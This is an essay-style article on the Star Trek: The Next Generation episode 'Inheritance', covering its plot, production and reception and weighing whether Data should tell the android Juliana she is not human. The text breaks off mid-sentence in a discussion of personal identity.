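# The Star Trek: The Next Generation episode "Inheritance" and the android who believes she is human

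## The story and the making of the episode

"Inheritance" is the tenth episode of the seventh season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American science fiction series about the crew of the starship Enterprise in the twenty-fourth century. It first aired on 22 November 1993. In the episode, the android Data meets Juliana Tainer, the former wife of the man who built him. She turns out to be an android too, a copy her husband made of the real Juliana when she was dying, but she believes she is human. Data has to decide whether to tell her.

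Data, an officer on the Enterprise, is an android with a fictional type of artificial brain called a positronic brain. He has no emotions and has always wanted to be human. Noonien Soong, a reclusive cyberneticist, built him on the colony world of Omicron Theta. Soong had already built Lore, who looked like Data but had emotions. *Android Ancestry*, Stobie's guide to the Soong androids on the official *Star Trek* site, describes those emotions as unstable and troubling. Soong shut Lore down, but Lore later came back and sided with the Crystalline Entity, the spacefaring creature that had wiped out the colony. Data met Soong once, in the earlier episode "Brothers", in which Soong died. Reactor's *Star Trek* rewatch (2012) recounts that Lore took the emotion chip Soong had made for Data and threw Soong into a wall. Data has also built a daughter, Lal, and lost her when her brain failed.

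### The visitor from Atrea IV

The Enterprise has come to Atrea IV, a planet that will become uninhabitable in thirteen months because its molten core is solidifying. Two geologists, Pran Tainer and his human wife Juliana, brief the crew. Data and the chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, propose to drill down with the ship's phasers and inject plasma to melt the core again. After the meeting, Juliana stays behind and tells Data that she was Soong's wife, that she helped to create him, and that in a way she is his mother.

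Data does not remember Juliana. She explains that she and Soong erased his memories of what she calls his childhood, when he struggled to control his limbs, had no manners and saw no reason to wear clothes. They then switched him off and loaded the colonists' journals into his brain. The Crystalline Entity attacked before they could switch him on again, and she says they left him behind because the escape pod had room for only two.

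Soong never mentioned a wife, so Data checks Juliana's story. According to Keith DeCandido's recap for Reactor, Data finds old travel records showing that Soong and a Juliana O'Donnell took a four-day trip together to Mavala IV, where she claims they eloped because her mother disapproved of him. The records are consistent with her story but don't prove a marriage. La Forge points out that she has no motive to lie, and Data goes back to her and says, "I would like to get to know you better... Mother," as quoted on IMDb's *Inheritance* page.

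They grow close. Data plays the violin for her, shows her his paintings and tells her about Lal, whose story upsets her. She says that Soong had three failed prototypes before Lore, and that the couple then had to dismantle Lore too. She had not wanted Soong to try again. She then confesses that the pod did have room for Data, and that she made Soong leave him behind because she feared he would become like Lore.

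Later, at work on the planet, Data asks her whether she would have abandoned a biological son. She admits that she would not. But she denies that she valued him less for being a machine. She had loved Lore like a son, taking him apart was the hardest thing she had ever done, and she could not face doing it twice. Data accepts this. (DeCandido wonders, reasonably, why a couple with a spare place in the pod took no other colonist.)

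By now Data has begun to watch her, and he later gives Riker, the first officer, his reasons:

- She did complex calculations at great speed without a computer. When the drilling ran into trouble she reprogrammed the beam almost at once. On its own this proves little, since a gifted geologist might manage it.
- Her blinks followed the formula that Soong had used for Data's, which the script calls a Fourier system. A real Fourier series adds up regular waves of different frequencies, and the sum can look irregular although the formula fixes every value. Blinks spaced in this way seem random to a human observer, while someone who has the formula can predict the next one.
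- She joined him on the viola in a Handel piece, and her performance at the recital matched the rehearsal exactly, in every pitch and intonation. Human players cannot do that.

The blinking is the most telling of these clues because it suggests that Soong built Juliana, not just that she is a machine. Riker remarks that only Data could have noticed it.

Data goes straight from the recital, still holding his violin, to ask the ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, for Tainer's medical records. He won't say why he wants them, but she shows him the records, which describe a healthy sixty-seven-year-old woman. Then a cave-in on the planet injures Pran, and Data and Tainer beam down to finish the job before the cavern collapses. They succeed, but tremors cut them off from the beam-out point, and they can only get back to it by jumping off a cliff. TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis* gives its height as thirty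 feet. Data insists that Tainer jump, which makes more sense once the viewer knows what he suspects. She lands so hard that her arm comes off, exposing the circuitry inside.

### How Soong made the android Juliana, and how he hid her

In sickbay, Crusher finds no damage that would explain why the patient is still unconscious. La Forge finds a chip in her head that isn't connected to any of her other systems. Data runs it on the holodeck, the ship's room for interactive holograms, and a middle-aged Soong appears to answer questions about her. When Data gives his name, the hologram switches to a set of responses that Soong wrote in case his son found her.

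Soong explains in his recording that there was a human Juliana, born Juliana O'Donnell, who married him and helped him build Lore and Data. The Crystalline Entity's attack gravely injured her, and she was in a coma by the time the couple reached their refuge, Terlina III. Soong could not bear to lose her, so he built an android in her likeness and copied her memories into its positronic brain by a technique he calls synaptic scanning, without knowing whether it would work. A few days after the human Juliana died, he activated the android, who looked up at him, smiled and recognised him. She thought she had recovered from her injuries. "As far as she knew I was her husband," Soong recalls, and he never told her otherwise. Her guilt about the escape pod is therefore guilt over something the human Juliana did before the android existed.

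The disguise had to hold up for decades, so Soong made Juliana look far more human than Data, with his pale skin and yellow eyes. Her skin shows veins and capillaries. She has tear ducts and sweat glands, and during the work in the magma pocket the camera lingers on her sweating while Data watches. A processor sends out a false biological signal, so the sickbay bed still reads her as human while her circuits lie open in front of Crusher and La Forge. Transporter records of her body also look human. La Forge can't identify her through his visor either. According to the fan encyclopaedia Memory Alpha, he can normally see a halo of energy around a Soong-type android, but she apparently has none.

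Ageing was the harder problem, because a wife who never grew older would have revealed that she was an android. An ageing program changes her skin and hair and adjusts her vital signs to match. At the end of a long life, another program will shut her down permanently, and everyone, including her, will take it for a natural death.

Soong added the shutdown program for accidents such as the one on the cliff, but accounts of what it does differ. Eruditorum Press' *What Are We?* holds that learning the truth would make Juliana "self-terminate", and sees a possible plot hole because nobody mentions this when Data asks his colleagues for advice. In DeCandido's much milder account, she falls unconscious and, once the chip is back in her head, wakes as if nothing had happened. TV Tropes' *Recap* agrees, and adds that she forgets the discovery. So does Sleep With Me's *Data's Mom*, a bedtime podcast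 that retells the scenes almost line by line.

The milder account is almost certainly right, because it is what happens on screen. Her arm comes off, she loses consciousness without any damage to explain it, Data replaces the chip, and she wakes. The deadly version may come from confusing the shutdown program with the one that ends her life in old age. The complaint is still partly valid. If she faints and forgets whenever she learns what she is, telling her would achieve nothing unless Data or La Forge first disabled the program, and nobody in the consultation mentions this.

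The android Juliana eventually left Soong. He blames his obsession with his work and his failure to tell her that he loved her, and he is sure that the human Juliana would have left too. In *Inheritance*, a review posted online soon after the broadcast, Lynch (1993) notes that the hologram speaks of her departure as past, yet Soong could hardly have put a chip in her head after she had gone. Lynch guesses that he implanted it a day or two before she left and spoke as though she had already gone. That would fit Soong's admission, reported by TV Tropes, that he had always expected her to leave.

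### The decision and the farewell

Soong's hologram asks Data to let her live out her days as a human. Data asks whether he believes she should not know the truth. "Truth? Truth is, in every way that matters, she is Juliana Soong." (Written versions usually smooth the reply into "The truth? The truth is...".)

Data takes the question to Crusher, Captain Jean-Luc Picard and the ship's counsellor, Deanna Troi. He tells them that Soong's wishes are "not necessarily paramount" and that he has trouble separating her interests from his own, since he would like another android to share his life with. Crusher favours telling her. Troi opposes it, arguing that the news could devastate a woman who has always believed herself human.

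Summaries of the episode differ on what Picard advises. According to DeCandido, both Picard and Crusher favor telling the android what she is. TrekToday's *Retro Review* attributes to Crusher the warning that another accident might expose the secret, and criticizes Picard for leaving the choice to Data. The podcast and TV Tropes instead attribute the warning to Picard, who says that she may find out some day and that it might be easier to hear it from Data. In the podcast's account, he then calls the question difficult and promises to support whatever Data decides. The podcast follows the scene most closely, so Picard most likely leans towards telling her but does not recommend it.

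Data puts the chip back. When she wakes, he tells her falsely that she broke her arm in the fall and that Crusher has repaired it. The crew keep the secret, and neither she nor her husband, Pran, learns that she is an android.

Before she leaves, Data tells her that his father said "he had only one great love in his life" and regretted never telling her how much he cared. Data is certain that he meant her. She can only suppose that Soong said this while he was alive, but Data heard it on the holodeck, from the chip that is now back in her head. She kisses him on the cheek, calls him son and beams away. The television series never returned to her, but Jeffrey Lang's licensed novel *Immortal Coil* did. In the novel, she dies as programmed, and another character reactivates her with full knowledge of what she is.

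### Script, casting and cut scenes

Dan Koeppel came up with the story and wrote the script with René Echevarria. Robert Scheerer directed. According to TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes*, in the first draft Soong built the android purely out of his own drive, not out of love for his wife. That motive would have made his plea for secrecy sound like an inventor protecting his best work. In the finished episode, the plea is much harder to dismiss because it comes from a widower.

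Fionnula Flanagan, who plays the android Juliana, had already appeared in the sister series *Deep Space Nine* and would later play a Vulcan ambassador in *Enterprise*. Brent Spiner plays both Data and Soong, including in the holodeck scene where they argue. He had played Soong as an old man in "Brothers" and as a young man in "Birthright", and here he plays him at a third age. According to IMDb's trivia page, Flanagan spent a long time learning six to eight bars of viola music so that her playing in the recital would look convincing. TrekCore reports that the crew waxed the bows to keep them silent during the dialogue and added the music afterwards, so the audience does not hear her play.

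Four scenes or parts of scenes were cut from the episode. The entry *Deleted Scenes: S07E10 – Inheritance* in an online episode guide describes more talk of Soong's eccentricity, a speech by Tainer on the power of guilt, and friends congratulating the players after the recital. Without the congratulations, the episode goes directly from the music to Data acting on his suspicions. In the fourth cut scene, Data asks Troi for advice about his mother. The official synopsis that TrekCore reproduces still includes such a conversation, so its writer was probably working from the script.

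TrekCore also lists material on Pran's distrust of androids among the cuts, but some of it stayed in the episode. Early on, Pran wants someone to double-check Data's figures because a machine produced them. Lynch thought the moment was "complete nonsense" because Pran doesn't know that his own wife is an android. DeCandido thought the script wasted a chance by showing a man who distrusts machines, revealing that his wife is one, and then dropping the matter.

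### Reception

Lynch gave the episode 8 out of 10. He had doubted that Data needed a mother, but found the idea more plausible than he feared, partly because Data is the one character whose memories someone could simply remove. Flanagan's performance won him over completely. He thought the middle was too long, found the guilt over the escape pod unconvincing, and laughed at the geology, but he called the last part, from the growing suspicion onwards, "superb on all counts".

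DeCandido gave it 4. He objected that people sit in rooms and talk about things that happened decades ago while a routine technical crisis continues in the background. He wanted flashbacks to the childhood on Omicron Theta, the quarrels over Data's design and the moment at the escape pod. Yet he too found Data's final dilemma compelling, and he praised all four actors in it. The four-point gap between the two men's scores mostly reflects how much patience each had with the forty minutes before the ending.

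Later reviewers were similarly divided. Doux Reviews (2019) found the episode pleasant but not captivating, a product of a series running out of new stories, and thought Soong's hologram far too jovial for the news it delivers. Eruditorum Press loves the episode and believes that nearly everyone else dislikes it, which is hard to reconcile with its rating of 7.5 out of 10 from some 2,900 IMDb voters. TrekToday admires everything up to the consultation but is angry about the resulting decision. Lynch could not decide whether Data should have told her ("Quite honestly, I don't know"). Neither could Mark, who blogged about his first viewing of the series at Mark Watches and thought that Data would probably never know if he had chosen well.

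## The case for keeping the secret

Soong's hologram asks Data to let the android Juliana go on believing she is human. She remembers a girlhood, a disapproving mother, and the years she spent helping to build Lore and Data, and she has since left Soong and married Pran. If Data tells her what she is, she will have to reconsider her whole life and ask whether the girlhood was hers, whether she or a dead woman left Data behind, and what to say to Pran. Soong believes she is Juliana in every way that matters, so he thinks she would be torturing herself over a mistake. His plea does not depend entirely on that belief, because the news would hurt her even if she is a different person from the woman who died on Terlina III.

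Troi gives Data a second reason to stay silent, besides the fact that the news could devastate Juliana. According to DeCandido and TV Tropes, telling the android would rob her of the one thing Data has wanted all his life, to be human.

Troi's second reason fails if taken literally. Learning the truth would not change what the android Juliana is made of, so it could not make her stop being human. Troi is more persuasive if she means the experience of living as a human. Data paints, plays the violin and keeps a cat, but he always knows that he is an android. Juliana has never had to wonder whether her tears are real. Once she knew, she might wonder every time she cried, and even if Data reassured her, she could not go back to living without the question.

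Even so, Troi is inferring what Juliana would want from what Data wants. Data longs to be human because he knows he isn't, whereas the android Juliana already believes she is, and nobody on the ship knows how much she would mind learning the truth. Troi's argument was still well suited to persuading Data, and DeCandido thinks he took her advice. TrekToday's review angrily criticizes the decision but reluctantly excuses him because he may truly believe he would be happier not knowing what he is.

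### Data's conflict of interest

Data admits that he cannot easily separate what is good for the android Juliana from what is good for him, and Doux Reviews puts this admission at the top of its review. Lal is dead and Lore is shut down, but Data would have someone who shared his condition if Juliana knew what she was. When she leaves without knowing, he is again, as Lynch puts it, "the only self-aware android in existence".

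Data then chooses the option that leaves him alone. A selfish Data would have told Juliana the truth, so his silence is good evidence that he means what he says about her welfare. It is no evidence that he is right, because he would have made the same sacrifice if he had sincerely misjudged her.

Data's scruples about acting in his own interest may have misled him. Telling the android Juliana the truth would have given him a companion, but it would also have given her one, and he is the only person alive who could have helped her get used to being an android. If he ignored that benefit to her because he would have shared it, he gave her interests too little weight.

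Data could have had other motives for staying silent. Lynch suspects that he has more reverence for Soong's wishes than he would like to admit. Mark wonders whether Data resents how easily Juliana passes for human, and whether he is choosing what would make him happiest, though Mark ultimately reads the silence as a gesture of love. The jealousy theory is weak, because a jealous Data would have had good reason to expose her. Lynch's suspicion is harder to dismiss, since the outcome is exactly what Soong asked for. But Data remarks that his father's wishes are "not necessarily paramount", and according to the encyclopaedia entry *Juliana Soong*, he also says that he would have gone against Soong if he had concluded that the truth was best for her.

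By his own account, then, Data is being paternalistic, deciding for Juliana's own good rather than obeying his father. Ex Astris Scientia's *The Next Generation (TNG) Season 7 Reviews* defends his right to do so. The review supposes that Federation law probably entitles patients to see their complete medical records, but replies that she is not ill, and that in such an unprecedented case nobody is better qualified to decide than Data, an android and her "son". The first point is weak, because people don't lose the right to see their records by being healthy, and she has just been in sickbay with her arm detached. The second is better, but Data's expertise covers only part of the problem. He knows what it is like to be an android, but he has never believed himself human, and without emotions he cannot know from experience what it would be like to lose that belief.

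### What Data tells her

Data has three ways to keep the truth from Juliana, and he uses all of them. He can lie, by telling her something he believes is false so that she will believe it. He can mislead her, by saying something true that he expects her to misunderstand. Or he can stay silent and leave her existing belief alone.

When the android Juliana wakes, Data lies to her. He says that she broke her arm in the fall and that Crusher has repaired it. Her arm did break off when she fell, so a determined defender could call this merely misleading. But someone who tells a patient in sickbay that she has broken her arm means that she has fractured a bone, and Data knows that Juliana has not.

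Data's words at the farewell are more careful. He tells her, "My father told me that he had only one great love in ..." This is true if a man can tell his son something through a recording, as he could through a letter, but it is misleading because Data knows that she will picture a conversation with the living Soong. He adds that Soong "regretted never telling her how much he cared for her", which also reports the recording fairly and misleads her in the same way.

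Data then says, "I am certain he was referring to you." This statement is the hardest to judge true or false, because Soong loved a woman who died and then built another in her likeness. If the android is Juliana, as Soong insists, the statement is true. If she isn't, Data may be partly wrong, because Soong's great love may have been the dead woman. The regret would still fit the android, who lived with Soong for years without hearing that he loved her. Data would be lying only if he didn't believe what he said, and nothing in the scene suggests he didn't.

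Data also says nothing to Juliana about the chip, the hologram, or the program that will end her life. He doesn't tell Pran either, so Pran goes home without knowing what happened to his wife. Data will have to keep the secret up, because he promises to visit Juliana on his next leave.

Many people feel that the farewell is more honest than the talk in sickbay. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that this preference for misleading over lying is often unfounded. She imagines a dying woman who asks whether her son is well. Her visitor saw the son happy and healthy yesterday, but knows he has since died in an accident. The visitor could lie and say the son is fine, or say truthfully that the son was happy when he saw him yesterday. Saul doubts that the second answer is any better, since the visitor wants the mother to believe the same falsehood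 either way.

Her argument applies to the scene in sickbay. Data could have told the android Juliana only that she had fallen and that Crusher had treated her arm. That would have been true, but it would have left her with the same false belief. He could hardly have said nothing, because a woman who blacks out after a jump and wakes in sickbay will want to know what happened. Anyone who defends keeping the secret therefore has to defend deceiving her, not just argue that Data had no duty to volunteer the truth.

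In one respect, Data's misleading farewell is easier to defend than what Saul's visitor says, because it tells Juliana a truth that matters to her. She left Soong partly because he had never told her that he loved her, and Data lets her know that he did without revealing how he found out.

### Paternalism and the right not to know

John Stuart Mill, who opposed most paternalism, allowed an exception in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step on to an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

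The usual way to respect people's choices is to give them the facts and let them decide. This does not work for the android Juliana, because learning the truth may itself hurt her. Data cannot ask whether she would like to know that she is an android without telling her.

An old medical doctrine, therapeutic privilege, lets a doctor withhold information when disclosing it would itself do serious harm. The UK Supreme Court kept a narrow version in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), for risks whose disclosure a doctor reasonably believes would be seriously detrimental to the patient's health. Troi's first argument has the same form. Her evidence is weaker than a court would want, since she says only that the truth *could* devastate a woman she has known for a few days. But a modest chance of grave harm can be enough to justify silence when telling her would do little good, and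 it is not obvious what the android Juliana would gain in practice. She has no disease to treat, and she is programmed to die when she would expect to die anyway. In practice, knowing would mainly help her prepare for another accident.

Defenders of silence can also point out that it is reversible. Eruditorum Press observes that Data remains free to tell her later. If he tells her now and she is shattered, he can't take it back.

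This would be a strong reason to wait with a human patient, but it is weaker with an android, whose memories can be erased. Soong and the human Juliana erased Data's memories of his childhood, and Soong built a form of forgetting into the android Juliana. Doux Reviews imagines a better episode in which she finds out and becomes angry, and Data finally wipes her memory to make her happy again. In a gentler version, which nobody in the consultation considers, Data could tell her, stay with her, and offer to remove the memory. She would have to go through the shock before she could choose, and Data would have an alarming power over her mind, but the choice would be hers.

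The closest real parallel to the secret is predictive genetic testing. Huntington's disease is a fatal brain disease, and each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting it. Scientists identified the gene in 1993, the year the episode aired, and since then a blood test has been able to show whether a healthy person will develop the disease. No treatment stops it, and most people at risk choose not to take the test. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 entitles people to know the information collected about their health, but it also requires others to respect their wish not to know.

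A woman who declines the test for Huntington's knows that the disease runs in her family and roughly what the result might be, and she decides to live without knowing. The android Juliana hasn't made a similar choice, because she doesn't know there is anything to decide.

Whether Data can appeal to a right not to know on Juliana's behalf depends on what that right protects. Roberto Andorno, in *The right not to know* (2004), bases it on autonomy and holds that people must activate it by an explicit choice, so on his view Data cannot invoke it for her. Graeme Laurie, in *Genetic Privacy* (2002), treats it as a kind of privacy, an interest in not being confronted with unwanted facts about oneself. People can have that interest before they have expressed any wish, so it could give Data a reason to keep quiet. But he would have to weigh it against other reasons, and he would still need some idea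 of what she would want.

An English case is closer to Juliana's than the test is. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), a man with Huntington's forbade his doctors to tell his pregnant daughter about his diagnosis. She found out by accident after the birth, and later learned that she had inherited the gene. Like Juliana, she could not have asked for information she did not know existed, and a man in her family wanted it kept from her. The High Court held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality, but that they had not breached it. Soong has a weaker claim to secrecy than the father, because Soong's secret is about Juliana's body, while the father's diagnosis was about his own.

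Data could at least have asked Juliana whether an android who believed itself human would be better off knowing the truth. He had already asked her whether she would have abandoned a biological son, and she gave him an uncomfortable answer. She might have guessed why he was asking, but her answer would have told him more about her wishes than Soong or Troi could.

### The husband she left

TrekToday calls it outrageous that the crew should take the word of Soong, the husband Juliana left because he did not understand her. The complaint is fair about Soong's judgement of her feelings. He admits that he neglected her and failed to tell her he loved her, so he is a poor judge of what would make her happy. He also benefited from the secret while they lived together, because it gave him back his wife.

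By the time Data hears the request, though, Soong is dead and can gain nothing more from it. TV Tropes notes that he could have programmed the android never to leave him, and nobody would have known. Because he let her go, he probably didn't want only to possess her, and his plea for her happiness is easier to believe. He still has no authority over her, and Data can trust his knowledge of how she was built while doubting his judgment of her feelings.

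His expertise matters most for the shutdown program, which would make telling her pointless for as long as it runs. Eruditorum Press argues that, on purely practical grounds, the program should have made silence the obvious choice, and suggests that Troi may have been thinking of the program when she spoke of the harm the shock could do. Doux Reviews complains that something should have revealed her nature to her in all those years. Perhaps something did and the program made her forget, though whoever revived her would also have had to keep the secret.

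Soong wrote the program to prevent Juliana from finding out that she is an android, so its existence does not show that she is better off not knowing. If Data treats it as a separate reason for silence, he counts Soong's wish twice, once as a request and once as the program that enforces it.

The program does make telling her the truth harder to justify. Disabling it would mean altering her positronic brain while she was unconscious, without her permission and perhaps without knowing what else might change. A defender of the secret can fairly say that this would also be paternalistic, and more invasive than a lie about a broken arm.

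## The case for telling her

Crusher thinks Data should tell the android Juliana what she is. Picard argues that one accident has already exposed her and another could, and that she would find it easier to hear the truth from Data than from a stranger. Mark raises the worse possibility that she might find out on her own.

This argument would work even if the truth did Juliana no good. Its premise is that she may learn the secret whatever Data does, so what matters is who is with her when she learns it. Troi's prediction of harm then becomes a reason to tell her, because the worse the shock, the more she will need someone who can explain the truth.

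If Juliana lost an arm at home on Atrea IV, Soong's shutdown program would make her black out, and once revived she would remember nothing about it. A stranger could hardly break the news to her, but everyone standing over her would know, and she would be helpless. TrekToday's review describes a scenario in which terrified people tear her limb from limb. In its more hopeful version, Pran guesses what Soong did, keeps the curious away and somehow works out how to revive her. He then tells her the truth for her own safety, in case she breaks down again when he isn't there to explain her to the doctors.

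The mob is hard to believe in, because the Atreans have just let an android drill into their planet, and the worst that any of them says about him is that somebody should check his figures. They could learn about Juliana from Soong's recording if they found the chip and had something to play it on, but they would still have to repair her. On the Enterprise she had La Forge, who has spent years maintaining Data. Nobody on Atrea IV is likely to have worked on a Soong-type android. TrekToday expects the ground there to keep shaking while the core settles, so a geologist like Juliana could easily be caught in another cave-in.

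Data could reduce this danger by telling Pran or a doctor on Atrea IV instead of Juliana. But if he told Pran, a second husband would be hiding the truth about her body from her. If someone at home has to know, she has the best claim to be told.

### "She doesn't need protection"

TrekToday's review also argues from Juliana's character. She left a husband who gave her less love than she thought she deserved, and found work and happiness elsewhere. She admits her failings directly to Data. The reviewer suggests that Soong may be remembering a woman still scarred by leaving Data behind, rather than the woman now in sickbay. The reviewer is hardest on Picard, because his job is to seek out new life, yet he leaves the decision about the most advanced android ever built to her next of kin without getting to know her.

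The review overstates some of this. Of Data's three advisers, only Troi argues for silence, but the review complains that almost everyone on the ship thinks Juliana would prefer not to know. Juliana had also been against building another android after taking Lore apart, but the review cites her willingness to help as proof of her toughness.

Juliana's confession to Data is better evidence of what she thinks about painful truths. Data had believed her first story about the escape pod, and she could have let him go on believing it, but she told him, "I lied", as Ex Astris Scientia quotes her. She evidently thought he should know what had happened to him, even though the truth made her look much worse. She may also have wanted to relieve her guilt, and she knew that Data has no feelings to hurt. Still, the confession is the closest the episode comes to showing her own opinion on the question,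 and nobody mentions it in the consultation.

TrekToday also says more is at stake than Juliana's happiness. By studying her, Data might learn how to build another Lal whose brain would not fail, and people who had met an android so like themselves might stop seeing Data as something to take apart. These benefits are a poor reason to upset her. In the earlier episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989), a Starfleet scientist wants to dismantle Data to make more androids, and Picard defends Data's right to refuse. Juliana should have the same right. She might be delighted to help Data build her a second granddaughter, but she can't offer or refuse while she thinks she is human.

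### The decisions that silence takes from her

Crusher and Picard worry about how Juliana will find out. A different argument for telling her, from autonomy, would apply even if Data could guarantee that she never would:

1. A competent adult is entitled to make the main decisions about her own medical care, her marriage and, as far as anyone can, the length of her life.
2. She cannot make those decisions properly without the facts that bear most heavily on them.
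3. The fact that Juliana is an android bears heavily on all three.
4. Data knows this fact, and she has no realistic way to discover it for herself.
5. If he withholds it, he takes those decisions away from her.

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok makes a similar point about deception in general. A lie can hide some of a person's options from her, which gives the liar power over her choices without force.

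Medical care is the clearest example. Because Juliana's body registers as human on medical scanners, a doctor on Atrea IV could miss a serious fault, such as one in her positronic brain, which is the same general kind as the one that failed in Lal. Hers has run for decades without trouble, so the risk may be small, but if she knew about it, she could ask La Forge to check her now and then.

Her marriage complicates the case, because Pran distrusts machines and has unknowingly married one. If Juliana knew, she could decide whether to tell him, but she might also spend the rest of her life afraid that he would leave her, or keeping from him the kind of secret that Soong kept from her. That is a reason for silence if her happiness comes first. But the argument from autonomy is only that the choice belongs to her, even if it is a miserable one. Pran's distrust may not go very deep either, since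 asking for a second check on some calculations is far from rejecting a wife he has lived with for years.

The strongest reason to tell Juliana is that she might be able to live longer. Soong programmed her to die at about the age she already expects to. If she knew she was an android, she could ask Data and La Forge to try to remove the program, and she might then live for another century, an option no human woman of sixty-seven has. She might refuse, out of love for Pran or because she does not want to outlive everyone she knows. But by not telling her, Data keeps her from making that choice and leaves Soong's decision about when she dies in place.

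A defender of silence can accept all five steps and still answer that Data should wait, since he can always tell her later. The program that ends her life weakens this answer. Once it runs, Data can no longer tell her, so his silence becomes as permanent as disclosure would have been. The longer he waits, the less time she has to use what he could tell her. In the chronology of the licensed novels, she has only about four years left when she beams away. Waiting makes sense if Data intends to reconsider before then, perhaps after learning more about what she would want. Nothing on screen shows that he has such a plan or has asked Soong's hologram for the date.

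### Could she bear it?

Troi says that the truth could devastate Juliana. An Eruditorum Press essay questions this, because Juliana left Data behind out of fear, not because she valued biological life above mechanical life, and if she distrusted anyone, it was Soong. She might therefore see her own android life as worthwhile too. The essay calls her "Human+", a human who has become something more, and suggests that she could probably do a good deal with the knowledge. It notes that an official companion book, *Star Trek: The Next Generation 365*, criticizes Troi on similar grounds.

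Juliana's love for Lore and her tears over Lal support part of this. But her reason for leaving Data behind could make the news more frightening for her. She feared that he would turn out like Lore, who, like her, had emotions. If she learned that she is an android, she might wonder whether she too could become dangerous. Data could point out that she has lived among people for decades without harming anyone. But she could reply that Data never harmed anyone as a child, and she abandoned him anyway.

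Respect for androids would help her accept only part of the news. She would also learn that the woman whose childhood she remembers is dead, and that her first husband knew this every day they lived together. Those two facts could be very hard to bear, even for someone at ease with being an android. TrekToday hopes she would take her own existence as proof that Soong loved her too much to let her go. Perhaps she would, but she might equally conclude that he had loved someone else and built her as a substitute.

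The review also raises the possibility that Juliana already suspects she is an android. She has worked with androids, so she may have noticed something odd about her blinking or her viola playing, and she may fear that she is going mad because every medical scan shows her as human. If so, the truth would be a relief. The shutdown program makes such a suspicion unlikely, though, unless suspicion alone would not trigger it.

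People who have received similar news offer some guidance. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins et al., 1992) followed people who took an early form of the test. A year later, those who had learned that they probably carried the gene were no more distressed than before they took it. This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions that the truth would ruin Juliana. But these people had chosen to take the test and had counselling before and after it, whereas Juliana would have had no chance to prepare.

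Adoptees who learn late in life that they were adopted are closer to Juliana's position. *Delaying Adoption Disclosure* (Baden et al., 2019) surveyed 254 adult adoptees and found more distress and lower life satisfaction among those who had learned at age three or later than among those who had always known. Juliana can no longer learn early, so the finding is mostly a reason to fault Soong, who could have told her in the first week. The study cannot show that late disclosure is worse than none, because nobody can survey adoptees who still don't know.

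Mark, who is adopted and has met his biological mother, warns that such reunions are not as deeply satisfying as people imagine. Data hopes that a shared nature would bring him closer to Juliana, but she might not feel any closer to him, at least at first.

The evidence suggests that the truth would hurt Juliana badly but that she would probably recover, especially with Data's help. Both this prediction and Troi's are guesses about one unusual person.

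### Rayna, Soji and the Juliana of the novels

*Star Trek* has similar stories about other androids. In "Requiem for Methuselah" (1969), an episode of the original series, an immortal man named Flint has built an android, Rayna, to be his companion, and he intends that she never learn what she is. Captain Kirk falls in love with her and fights Flint over her. Each man demands that she choose him, and she collapses and dies.

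Rayna's death supports Troi less than it first seems to. Spock, the ship's science officer, explains that Rayna loved both men, had only just begun to feel emotions, and could not bear to hurt either of them. Her last words suggest she knew she had not been human, but neither she nor Spock blames that knowledge for her death. Juliana has had emotions for decades, and she has survived leaving one man and marrying another.

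Soji Asha, in the first season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), is a better comparison. She is an android who believes she is a human scientist. Narek, a Romulan spy, becomes her lover and encourages her doubts so that he can find where her makers built her. She scans her childhood photographs and keepsakes and finds that none is much more than three years old. Once Narek has what he needs, he locks her in a room and tries to kill her.

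Soji escapes and meets Picard, but she suspects that his kindness is another trick. She begins to recover at the home of Riker and Troi, now married. Troi, who once advised Data to keep the truth from Juliana, scolds Picard for making light of Soji's distrust. Later Soji nearly helps other androids summon machines that would wipe out organic life, but changes her mind. Her story fits Crusher's argument well, since much of the damage comes from the man who leads her to the truth. It is a weaker reply to Troi's argument, because Soji's childhood never happened to anyone and, unlike Juliana, she has no husband or long career to lose.

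In Jeffrey Lang's novel *Immortal Coil* (2002), Juliana learns that she is an android. Flint, the man who built Rayna, reactivates Juliana after her programmed death. She copes with the truth, but the novel makes this easier for her because the human life that Troi wanted to protect is already over. The novel is also outside the official continuity of the films and television series, so it doesn't settle what would have happened to her on screen. DeCandido notes that she appears again in David Mack's *Cold Equations* trilogy. Doux Reviews looked for a novel that used what the episode had left unexplored, and was disappointed that her further stories all take place after her death.

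None of these outcomes is evidence of how a mind like Juliana's would react. Rayna dies because a writer wanted a tragedy, and Soji recovers because the writers needed her for later episodes. Lang could just as easily have made Juliana despair. But such stories can help separate the effect of learning the truth from the effect of the circumstances, which the discussion on the Enterprise doesn't distinguish. Soji's distress has a lot to do with Narek, and Rayna's with two men who would not leave her alone. Data would be a much kinder messenger than Narek, and he could give Juliana as much time as she needed.

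## Is she Juliana, and is she conscious?

Soong tells Data that "in every way that matters, she is Juliana Soong", which amounts to saying that the android is wrong about her body and right about everything else. But this treats three questions as one: whether she is human, whether she is the same person who married him, and whether she feels anything at all. The answers can differ. She might be Juliana in an artificial body, a new person with a dead woman's memories, or a machine that behaves like Juliana and feels nothing.

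The easiest question is whether she is human. Biologically she isn't, and Soong doesn't claim she is. In a looser sense she has lived a human life, with a career, a marriage and much regret. Eruditorum Press holds that by any reasonable standard she is Juliana, and also that she is not human. Both can be true only if a person can stop being human and remain the same person, which philosophers dispute.

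### The same person?

Soong's best support comes from the English philosopher John Locke. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (second edition, 1694), Locke imagines that a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and brings the prince's memories with it. He concludes that the resulting man is the same person as the prince, although he looks like the cobbler to everyone else. For Locke, consciousness of the same past makes someone the same person. The android Juliana remembers eloping with Soong as something she did, so by Locke's test she is the woman who eloped with him.

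Memory alone is too strict a test, because people forget. Thomas Reid pointed out in 1785 that an old general may remember a battle he fought as a young officer, but not the flogging that the officer still remembered from boyhood. By Locke's test the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. The theory of psychological continuity avoids this by counting overlapping links. Derek Parfit gives a careful version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), on which a later person is the same as an earlier one if:

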